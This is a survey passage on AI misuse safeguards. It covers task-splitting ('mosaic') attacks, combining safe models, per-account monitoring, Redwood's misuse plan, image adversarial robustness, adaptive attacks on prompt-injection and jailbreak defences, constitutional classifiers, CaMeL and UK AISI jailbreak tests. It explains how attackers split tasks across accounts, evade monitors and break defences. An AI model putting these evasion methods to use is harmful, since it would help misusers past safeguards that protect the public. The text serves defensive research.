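A user can get around safeguards by splitting a harmful task into separate requests, so that the model does most of the work without being given the whole task. Glukhov and colleagues, who also made the undecidability argument, called such requests "mosaic prompts" in 2023. Each function inside a piece of ransomware can be harmless by itself, so a user could request the functions in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Isaac Asimov described the same tactic before chatbots existed. He imagined robots that could not knowingly harm anyone, and a poisoner who got around this by giving several robots one innocent step each.

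In the extreme case, a service that permits only two answers could still leak any text one bit at a time, over many conversations. But the user has to know how the parts fit together. For example, a user could spell out any recipe using letters supplied by a service, but only if they already knew the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues therefore accept that the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

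Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether a second AI model could turn one model's harmless output into something harmful. They paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that mostly complies. The strong model did the difficult, harmless part of each task and the weak model did the easy, harmful part. In one experiment, the models had to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw, for 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3% of the time alone and Claude 3 Opus never did, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus.

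Two further experiments gave similar results. For explicit images of people in unrealistic settings, success rose from 2% to 30%. For hacking scripts, the weak model had to invent the harmless tasks itself, and the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the better of the two models alone. Claude wrote the programming and hacking tasks and GPT-4 judged the code, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Jones and colleagues also did not thoroughly try to jailbreak the strong models, which might have worked better.

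Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured the information that an attacker gains from a set of harmless answers. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and recorded how much probability the attacker's model gave to the correct option before and after it questioned a larger model. Their measure of leakage is

p(after) × log [ p(after) / p(before) ]

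Because of the first factor, the measure depends on the attacker's final confidence. A ninefold rise from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98, while a ninefold rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, split questions leaked 0.95 on average in biology, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak method called PAIR. They also set off the safety filter less often, about 0.3 times per attack compared with 1.2. In chemistry, the advantage of split questions with the same attacker was within the noise.

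The paper also proves that limiting such leaks makes a model less useful. If a developer caps the average leak from any one answer at ε, someone who asks k questions in separate conversations can collect up to kε, provided the answers are independent in a certain technical sense. The paper proposes enforcing the cap by withholding answers at random. Suppose the most revealing question leaks one unit, and the developer wants 100 conversations to leak no more than half a unit in total. The service may then answer such questions only once in 200 times, even for honest users. The limit is this strict because the service in the proof has no memory of earlier conversations, so it must treat every question as if 99 others had come before it.

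### Newer tests of splitting

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) objected that strong models readily answer many of the questions in these earlier tests, so an attacker would have no reason to split them. They generated thousands of new questions and kept 50 in biology that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong, and strong models with little safety training in the subject answered the same way. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. The best of four ordinary jailbreak methods raised this to 19%, and splitting the questions raised it to between 45% and 51%.

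The rise from 1.3% overstates what the attacker gained, because a refusal scores zero, which is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test. Qwen2.5-7B, the weak model that split the questions, scored about 30% when it also answered the parts itself, so GPT-5's help added around 20 percentage points. Attackers with better models of their own gained less. Qwen2.5-72B went from 68% to 78% with GPT-5's help, and Qwen3-235B stayed at 73%, so someone who can download a good enough model doesn't need to trick GPT-5.

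Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, split two harmful goals, a phishing kit and a simple incendiary weapon, into parts and compared ways of delivering them to nine models. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. The rate did not rise meaningfully for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sending the parts separately therefore helps attackers against many models, but some developers have made it much less effective, at least for these two goals.

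### Judging the account

A developer can judge a message alongside the account's other activity. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards, from an account with hundreds of requests, than to judge each request alone. If an attack has already happened, an analyst can also use it as evidence of intent. The prospect of a ban or prosecution may deter some people. In the hospital example, the consultant's account might contain months of repair work for other clients, while the criminal might next ask about selling medical records.

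Brown and colleagues describe fraudsters who used OpenAI's models to get remote jobs under false identities, making separate requests for cover letters and interview answers. They also cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers divided their intrusions into requests that looked plausible in isolation. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts. Such reports show that account monitoring catches some serious attackers, but not what share, because a company cannot count the attackers it missed.

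Experiments can measure how well a detector works because the researchers know who the attackers are. Brown and colleagues first tried Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, on single prompts. They scored it by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt as more harmful than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the parts of split tasks, and 0.76 after training on examples of them. They then gave a larger model the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history, rather than the most recent ones, because an attacker can bury a harmful request under hundreds of harmless ones. This detector scored 0.86 at telling harmful users from harmless ones. But when they set it to catch 90% of the attackers, more than four in five of its alarms were false. That is too unreliable to justify banning a customer, though it might be good enough to choose accounts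 for a person to review.

Isak and Dressman propose keeping an inventory for each user instead. Their system, Magnet, lists the components of various attacks, such as a page that captures passwords. After each session it ticks off any component the user has obtained, and it raises an alarm when the user has enough components of one attack. Harmless sessions don't remove ticks, so an attacker cannot use them to dilute the record. But ticks never expire, so a web developer who builds login pages and mailing tools could collect much of a phishing kit through ordinary work. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a different method, in which the service searches past sessions for requests with a related aim before it classifies a new one. The paper presents this search as only one part of a safeguard.

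Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitoring set-ups on simulated agents. Most caught between 78% and 96% of the split tasks while flagging no more than 10% of harmless conversations. Even a monitor that saw only the agent's latest message scored 0.90 on the measure that Brown and colleagues used, compared with 0.96 for one that read the whole conversation. The monitors probably did well because an agent has to act, and a harmful action is easier to recognise than a harmless-looking question about biology.

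The monitors did worse on timing. Pramod and colleagues wanted the first alarm to come after the agent's first harmful step but before it achieved the attacker's goal. The better monitors did this in only 33% to 50% of cases, and most of the other alarms came too early. An early alarm about a real attacker is a smaller failure than a late one, but it may rest on too little evidence to justify a ban. The attackers in this test did not try to evade the monitors, so a developer would probably see lower catch rates against attackers who did.

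### Redwood's plan for models that people can jailbreak

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. It describes how a company could contain the worst misuse even if attackers can jailbreak its models. Redwood assumes that a small group without top expertise would need hundreds of answers from a model to build a biological weapon, which would give the company hundreds of chances to notice.

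Under the plan, the company removes the relevant biology from its main model's training data and offers a separate biology model at a higher price, perhaps five times as much. Customers for this model must prove who they are, for instance with a passport. Several differently built monitors score every exchange. Some see only the question or only the answer, so that no single trick is likely to fool them all. Experts then read the most suspicious exchanges, perhaps one in a thousand. If they find work on a weapon, the company permanently bans the customer and informs the FBI. The company also bans customers who attempt a jailbreak.

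The monitors in this plan can be quite poor. Suppose they catch a given harmful request only 5% of the time, and the project needs 100 requests. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This calculation treats each request as a separate draw. If an attacker finds a wording that all the monitors miss, repeating it adds no risk of being caught, and the true chance of detection could be far lower. Redwood answers that attackers cannot practise because a failed attempt gets them banned. The number of requests matters just as much. With 10 requests instead of 100, the chance of catching one falls to 40%, and Redwood concedes that its case weakens if a few very good answers are enough. It also estimates that if more than 200 groups try, one would probably get through. It suggests that a company with more than three open FBI investigations should either close the biology service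 or make the monitoring much more reliable.

The plan for cybercrime is looser. Redwood doubts that a company could remove hacking skill from its main model or demand a passport from every customer, so it relies on limiting the volume of misuse. Because thousands of people already hack for a living, a model does great damage only by making their labour much cheaper. Redwood guesses that keeping damage below $100 million might mean stopping misuse before it reaches 100,000 requests. This reasoning depends on models not being far better than human hackers. It looks weaker for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which needs so little guidance that one request can start a long piece of work.

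Developers have since adopted parts of such a plan. For example, Anthropic reroutes biology requests and keeps 30-day records for Fable 5, and OpenAI gave selected testers early access to Astra. Vetting users lets a company tell the consultant from the criminal without finding a difference in the text of their requests, because only the consultant's firm can show a registration and a contract. Monitoring over 30 days is less helpful against a patient attacker, who can spread the parts of a task over a year and will outlast the records unless the company keeps suspicious conversations for longer.

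### Accounts that nobody can connect

All of this assumes that the company knows which requests come from the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it does not. Suppose three accounts each request one harmless component. They may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the answers. The company's records are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can tell the two apart. The consultant and the criminal posed the same problem with single messages instead of whole accounts.

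Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful tasks that split into harmless parts, and collected more than 11,000 ordinary requests for the same parts. They tested ten defences, allowing each to block at most 1% of these ordinary requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either exceeded these strict limits or failed to stop the attacks. Sun and colleagues also found that attackers who can retry learn from each refusal which requests will get through. A company that set looser limits could stop more attacks, but it would also block more requests from honest customers.

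The remedies that Sun and colleagues suggest all add something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for each new one. Brown and colleagues similarly note that every new account needs a payment method and perhaps a verified identity, and that many new accounts appearing at once may look suspicious. In Redwood's example, an attacker who spreads 100 requests over ten accounts can expect to lose about four of them. If each account costs a few dollars, the attacker replaces them and carries on, but if each requires a passport that leads to a real person, the first account caught may end the project.

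Identity checks establish who opened an account but not who is using it, so a criminal who steals or buys a verified account gets both its access and its good history. An attacker can also divide a task among several companies so that none of them sees enough to become suspicious. The experiments by Jones and colleagues included a simple version of this, since the weak model ran outside the strong model's service. Isak and Dressman's detector follows only one user identity, although they note that attackers in recent threat reports used several accounts and kinds of model. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, but the customers involved may have done nothing wrong.

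The checks burden honest users even when they work. A company can easily vet a large security firm, but it may turn away a student, a volunteer who maintains free software, or someone whose country issues documents it does not accept. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". With most of the models they tested, the better monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused a harmful request at once, even though no harm could follow. Redwood would tell customers not to expect privacy from powerful models, much as they do not expect it when they email a contractor. A consultant who has promised to keep a hospital's code confidential might then be unable to use the model.

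### Controls where the harm happens

Some controls work without knowing who asked a model for what. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. An attacker who needs such DNA has to get past this screening no matter which models or accounts helped with the plan. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker will look for one that does not.

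Faster patching helps in a similar way in computer security. If the hospital repairs its booking system before the criminal acts, the criminal's list of flaws is useless. A model that answers both requests may then do more good than harm, provided defenders ask first and act on the answer. But fixing a flaw often takes longer than finding it. Someone has to write the repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks it.

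Other harms have no such checkpoint. A fake intimate image harms the person it shows as soon as it spreads, and no later control can undo that. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that defences outside the model place a large burden on the rest of society, which must scan emails, repair software and learn to distrust photographs. They think AI developers have a moral duty to bear part of this burden, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but that no existing law requires them to.

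## Laboratory tests of defences

Researchers began testing defences against deliberate attackers on image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows, years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that such a network could mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Protecting an image classifier looks much easier than protecting a chatbot, since the attacker may alter the picture only slightly and the defender has to get just one label right. Nobody has fully managed it, and that failure is the best empirical evidence that weak safeguards reflect a limit of the technology.

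### Pictures that fool a network

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and the attacker may change every value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A network's robust accuracy is the share of photographs it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. Testers cannot try every permitted change, so they run a set of strong attacks. The measured accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

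Most early defences were eventually broken, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that those published at leading conferences have regularly fallen to variants of simple, known attacks. Many attacks use the network's gradient, a calculation of how much each pixel affects the answer. Some defences only scrambled the gradient, which stopped the standard attack but left weak spots that an adaptive attack could find. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures. Researchers later re-tested more than 50 defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and found that many were over ten percentage points less robust than their designers had reported. *Auto-ART* (2026), a newer testing framework, checks for scrambled gradients before scoring a network.

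One defence, adversarial training, has held up reasonably well. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answer for each altered picture. In symbols, the developer looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, δ for a permitted change and L for the size of the network's error. The inner step finds the worst change to each picture, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. With the ten-step attack that most developers use, each round of training costs about nine times as much as a normal one.

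*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust network labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary network labels 99.5% of unaltered ones correctly. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the most robust network labels 78.8% of unaltered photographs correctly and 62.12% under attack, even though the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much. The best ordinary network labels 91% of unaltered ones correctly. The best defence on the leaderboard therefore still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 photographs under attack, and it also makes the network less accurate on unaltered ones. The newest entry dates from 2024.

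In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes to estimate how far more computing power could improve robustness. Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, three points above the previous record. Extrapolating from their results, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

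People who were shown the attacked pictures also scored about 90%. The attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted, so part of the shortfall comes from the test. The result also suggests that a system can do far better than 75%, although the study was small, the attacks were aimed at a network, and nobody can compute the worst possible picture for a particular person.

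*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) proposes a geometric reason for the gap. Real photographs of one class, such as cats, vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 ways out of a possible 3,072, and most of them look like noise to a person. A set with so many dimensions fills almost the whole space of images, so every picture of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently labels as a cat.

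They made this precise with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the set is then about

(D − d) / 6

plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With D at 3,072, the distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is close to D. In 18 real networks, the more robust ones did have sets with fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts, but even the best remained far from the human range. This is a correlation, and other explanations of the same weakness exist. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, though, further patching of today's networks will not be enough, because developers would have to train networks that perceive pictures in a different way.

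The implications of the image results for chatbots are less clear. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that controlling a model's behaviour over all possible text is harder still, and a chatbot's attacker is not limited to tiny changes. But a chatbot can refuse a request, while an image classifier has to label every picture. The image tests also let the attacker study a copy of the network and try as often as they like, which a company can prevent for a closed model.

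### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied the lesson from images to language models. They thought the field had forgotten it. Designers of new defences were mostly testing them against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attacks that used little computing power and weren't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore chose 12 published defences and tailored their attacks to each one.

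Two of the 12 defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for an innocent user, such as an email or a web page. The defences are of four kinds. The first adds wording to the model's instructions, for example to mark which text it should trust. The second trains the model further on examples of attacks, and the third puts a separate classifier in front of it. The fourth relies on a secret. In Data Sentinel, for instance, the model has to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the suspicious text, and if it fails, the system treats this as a sign that the text has taken control of the model.

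| Family | Defence | Meant to stop | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | prompt injection | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | prompt injection | above 95% |
| | RPO | jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | jailbreaks | 100% |
| | StruQ | prompt injection | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | prompt injection | 96% |
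| Separate classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | prompt injection | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | prompt injection | 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel | prompt injection | above 80% accuracy at the attacker's task |
| | MELON | prompt injection | 95% |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their designers' reported results. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed collection but 96% of the adaptive attacks. Keeping MELON secret helped somewhat, since the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

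People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they solved all 40 challenges, which covered several defences, models and tasks. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues could compare the two, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

The results leave little reason to believe a claim of near-perfect protection that rests on a fixed list of attacks. They show much less about how hard each defence is to break, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately studied only whether it could be broken. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power. Against the separate classifiers, they also gave the automated attack each classifier's confidence score, which a company would normally keep private. All but one of those classifiers were small models built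 on BERT, a language model from 2018.

They also mostly tested the defences one at a time, although they report that their attacks still worked when they combined several classifiers. They did not test a complete commercial service, where account bans could cut short an attack that needs many tries.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, studied an attacker with far fewer resources: a small language model that ran on the same consumer graphics card as its target and had ten attempts at each harmful request. The layered defence marked the user's text as data, reminded the model of its safety duties, and had it review its answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the defence cut attack success on a fixed list of prompts from 34% to 9.7%. It cut the attacker model's success rate over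 ten attempts from 74.3% to 45%.

The defence therefore helped, but far less than the fixed list suggested. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6%, and from 8% to 25.6% on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the attacker's gain came from trying again. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the model's replies still got 41 past the layered defence. So a limit on retries might be more effective than some of the more sophisticated defences, but only a company that runs the model as a service can impose one.

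AI agents can now also improve attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help developed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

The main evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks that could elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

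The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the system should allow and block. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but block instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for each category in the list. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. They also added harmless exchanges from contractors. If a new danger appears, a developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

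The researchers used this material to train an input classifier and an output classifier. As the main model writes an answer, the output classifier estimates after each word or part of a word whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the service can stop the answer partway.

Sharma and colleagues report two main tests of different systems. In the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten dangerous questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, but nine contained more than six such answers. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude's users, so Anthropic could not have sold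 it.

The second system had smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects, and concentrated on chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. No human testers attacked it, so the 2025 paper does not show that one system both required little extra computation and resisted determined human attackers.

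A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) filled much of that gap. Further testing had revealed attacks that disguised a request or an answer so that a classifier reading only one of the two missed the harm. The disguises also hurt the attacker by making the main model perform worse. Its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. But the difference between the two suggested that someone might find a disguise that weakened the model less.

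The first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but used 50% more computation. The researchers then put a less computationally demanding classifier in front of it, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe does this first check. A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the main model's internal activity, so it can use information that the theorems about outside filters assume is unavailable to a filter. Because the main model has already computed those numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized model, it needs about 377,000 operations per word or piece of a word, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

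When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the final system averages the probe's score with the second classifier's. The two make fairly different mistakes, as defence in depth requires, so together they catch more than a pair of ordinary classifiers does.

A first check that uses little compute can also weaken a defence, because the requests it clears are not checked again. Bayoumi and colleagues abandoned an early design for this reason. Its first check cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by setting their first check to flag requests readily. It sends about 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, far more than the system finally refuses.

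They compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Computation (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
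| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

More engineering clearly reduced the computation required, with the final system using about one twenty-ninth as much as the older one. If the older one added about as much as the 23.7% in the 2025 paper, the new one adds less than 1%. Refusals fell from 0.38 percentage points in the earlier paper to 0.05% of requests, but most of that improvement came before this comparison, in which the older pair refused only 0.073%.

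The newer systems probably give better protection, but the evidence rests on a small number of vulnerabilities. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work. If that system were no better than the older pair, the expected number in as many attempts would have been three or four, and testers would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate for the older pair. The comparison is rough because the prizes, questions and protected models also changed between tests.

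Paid volunteers are not the most capable attackers. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The classifiers therefore made misuse harder but did not fully prevent it. Their cost also fell, which supports FAR.AI's view that developers who leave their models easy to break have a choice.

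The average refusal rate is low because the classifiers cover a few subjects that most customers never ask about. Chemists and biologists may be refused much more often than the 0.05% average across all traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and the probe in the later system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Computer security would be harder to cover because so many ordinary requests are dual use.

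### Limits on what an assistant may do

A developer can also limit the damage an attack can do without having to detect it. Most work on this approach concerns prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term in 2022, gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. A stranger sends a message telling the assistant to forward all the owner's mail to another address, and the assistant may obey. The owner has done nothing wrong, so checking their identity or account history would not help.

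Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web form, such as the one for a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this fix isn't possible for language models. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text, and nothing in its design enforces a boundary between them. Developers may therefore never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the centre advises designing systems that limit what a model can do if an attack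 succeeds.

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, puts the missing boundary outside the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Bob's last email. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A first model, the planner, sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch Bob's last email, extract the address, send the minutes there.
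2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send or delete anything, even if the email deceives it.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan. It attaches a label to every piece of data, recording where the data came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

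A hidden instruction in Bob's email cannot add a step to the plan, because the planner finishes before the email is opened. It can still change a value, for instance by supplying the attacker's address instead of Bob's. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that earlier designs that merely separated the two models did not deal with this. In CaMeL, labels mark the address as coming from an untrusted email and the minutes as confidential, so the interpreter can refuse to send the minutes.

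This gives a kind of guarantee that no classifier offers. If the interpreter works correctly and the rules are right, no wording in the email can cause a forbidden action, however many times an attacker tries. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks planted in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years in which he had seen "alarmingly little progress". The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. If the rules cover only actions, for example, a deceptive email could still make the second model give the user a false summary.

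How much a defence like CaMeL reduces an assistant's usefulness depends on the task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended assistant. But an assistant that may not take instructions from an email cannot do everything people want. If the user says "do whatever Anna asks in her message", the planner cannot plan the steps without reading the message, and reading it removes the protection. Strict rules also produce more requests for confirmation, which users may learn to approve without looking. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 11 researchers propose several related designs and acknowledge that these stop assistants from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They consider the security worth the loss of usefulness.

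CaMeL also depends on the user being honest. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so, as Bayoumi and colleagues note, the whole message is the attack and there is no trusted part to separate from the rest. If a customer asks for ransomware, CaMeL's planner treats the request as a legitimate command. A developer could restrict such a customer only by narrowing what the product can do. A booking assistant that can only choose among fixed actions and replies will never write ransomware, however the request is worded, but it is not a general-purpose system.

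## Tests of deployed models over time and across developers

Laboratory tests mostly examine one safeguard at a time, and often let the attacker see how it works. Someone who misuses a commercial model faces all of the developer's safeguards together and usually knows little about them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested commercial models with all their safeguards in place since 2023, and measures how long its experts take to break them. FAR.AI compared the leading developers in July 2026 and measured the cost of a cheap automated search.

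### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of two leading models released six months apart. In each test, an expert found a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons. Finding it took about 10 minutes for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one.

The two times measure different kinds of work, because the expert used an already public weakness against the older model but had to invent an attack on the newer one. An attacker now needs skill as well as time, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than 7 hours. But nobody knows how long the older model would have taken to break without the public attack, so the forty-fold difference does not reliably measure progress. The institute also does not name the models, so the change may partly reflect a difference between two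 companies.

The institute counts a jailbreak as successful only if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

Robustness also varied widely within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's work on safeguards, described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies thinks this explains why outsiders get contradictory impressions. If a company defends only a few subjects, it can truthfully report that its new model is robust while users post toxic output from it soon after launch. Robustness also differed between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours.

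The institute's testers have broken the safeguards of every system they have tried, so no developer has prevented misuse in the strictest sense. The number of hours the testers needed is relevant to prevention in the economic sense, because it measures how much effort an attack takes.

### Effort and ability

Models' capability was only weakly related to how well they resisted jailbreaks in a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. Some researchers had expected models to become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent, since a more intelligent model would recognise what an attacker was doing. UK AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often the competition's attacks succeeded against it. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness.

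More capable models showed a slight tendency to resist attacks better. But the institute warns that greater capability can also help the attacker, for example if the model understands a language that a weaker monitor does not. This is a practical example of the imbalance between model and filter that Ball and colleagues studied in theory.

Davies concludes that the gains came from effort and investment. The additions UK AISI names are new safety training, separate classifiers around the model, and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. It was well placed to see these because it worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers and with OpenAI on GPT-5, but it did not publish figures for what any company spent. The low R² is evidence against model ability as the explanation, but not against others, such as the skill of a company's security team or its willingness to block harmless requests.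 The competition also covered many kinds of harm, whereas the forty-fold difference was found only in biology.

Davies has become somewhat more hopeful about safeguards. In a February 2025 talk, *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025) called the situation in 2024 "very attacker dominant" and said that preventing jailbreaks forever would probably be too hard. He thought it more practical to find each new jailbreak quickly and fix the model. By December he saw real progress, but said defenders were still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. His own team had responded to each improvement in the defences with more sophisticated attacks.

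Expert hours, which Davies himself calls a "pretty rough metric", also depend on who the experts are and what the developer lets them see. When UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse for OpenAI, the company gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the rest separately. A criminal would have none of this help and would probably need longer, but could keep trying for months and copy whatever others publish.

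### Results from 2026

By late October 2026, UK AISI had not published a second edition of its *Trends Report*, so there are no newer times to compare with those from 2025. Its other work shows that attackers have kept improving, as Davies predicted. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a program exists, the hours an expert needed to invent an attack by hand are a less useful guide to what the next attacker will need. But the program has to query the live model many times, which costs money and gives the company a chance to notice the attack.

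The institute also tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. The security vendor Penligent says that, according to OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours to develop. They kept working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

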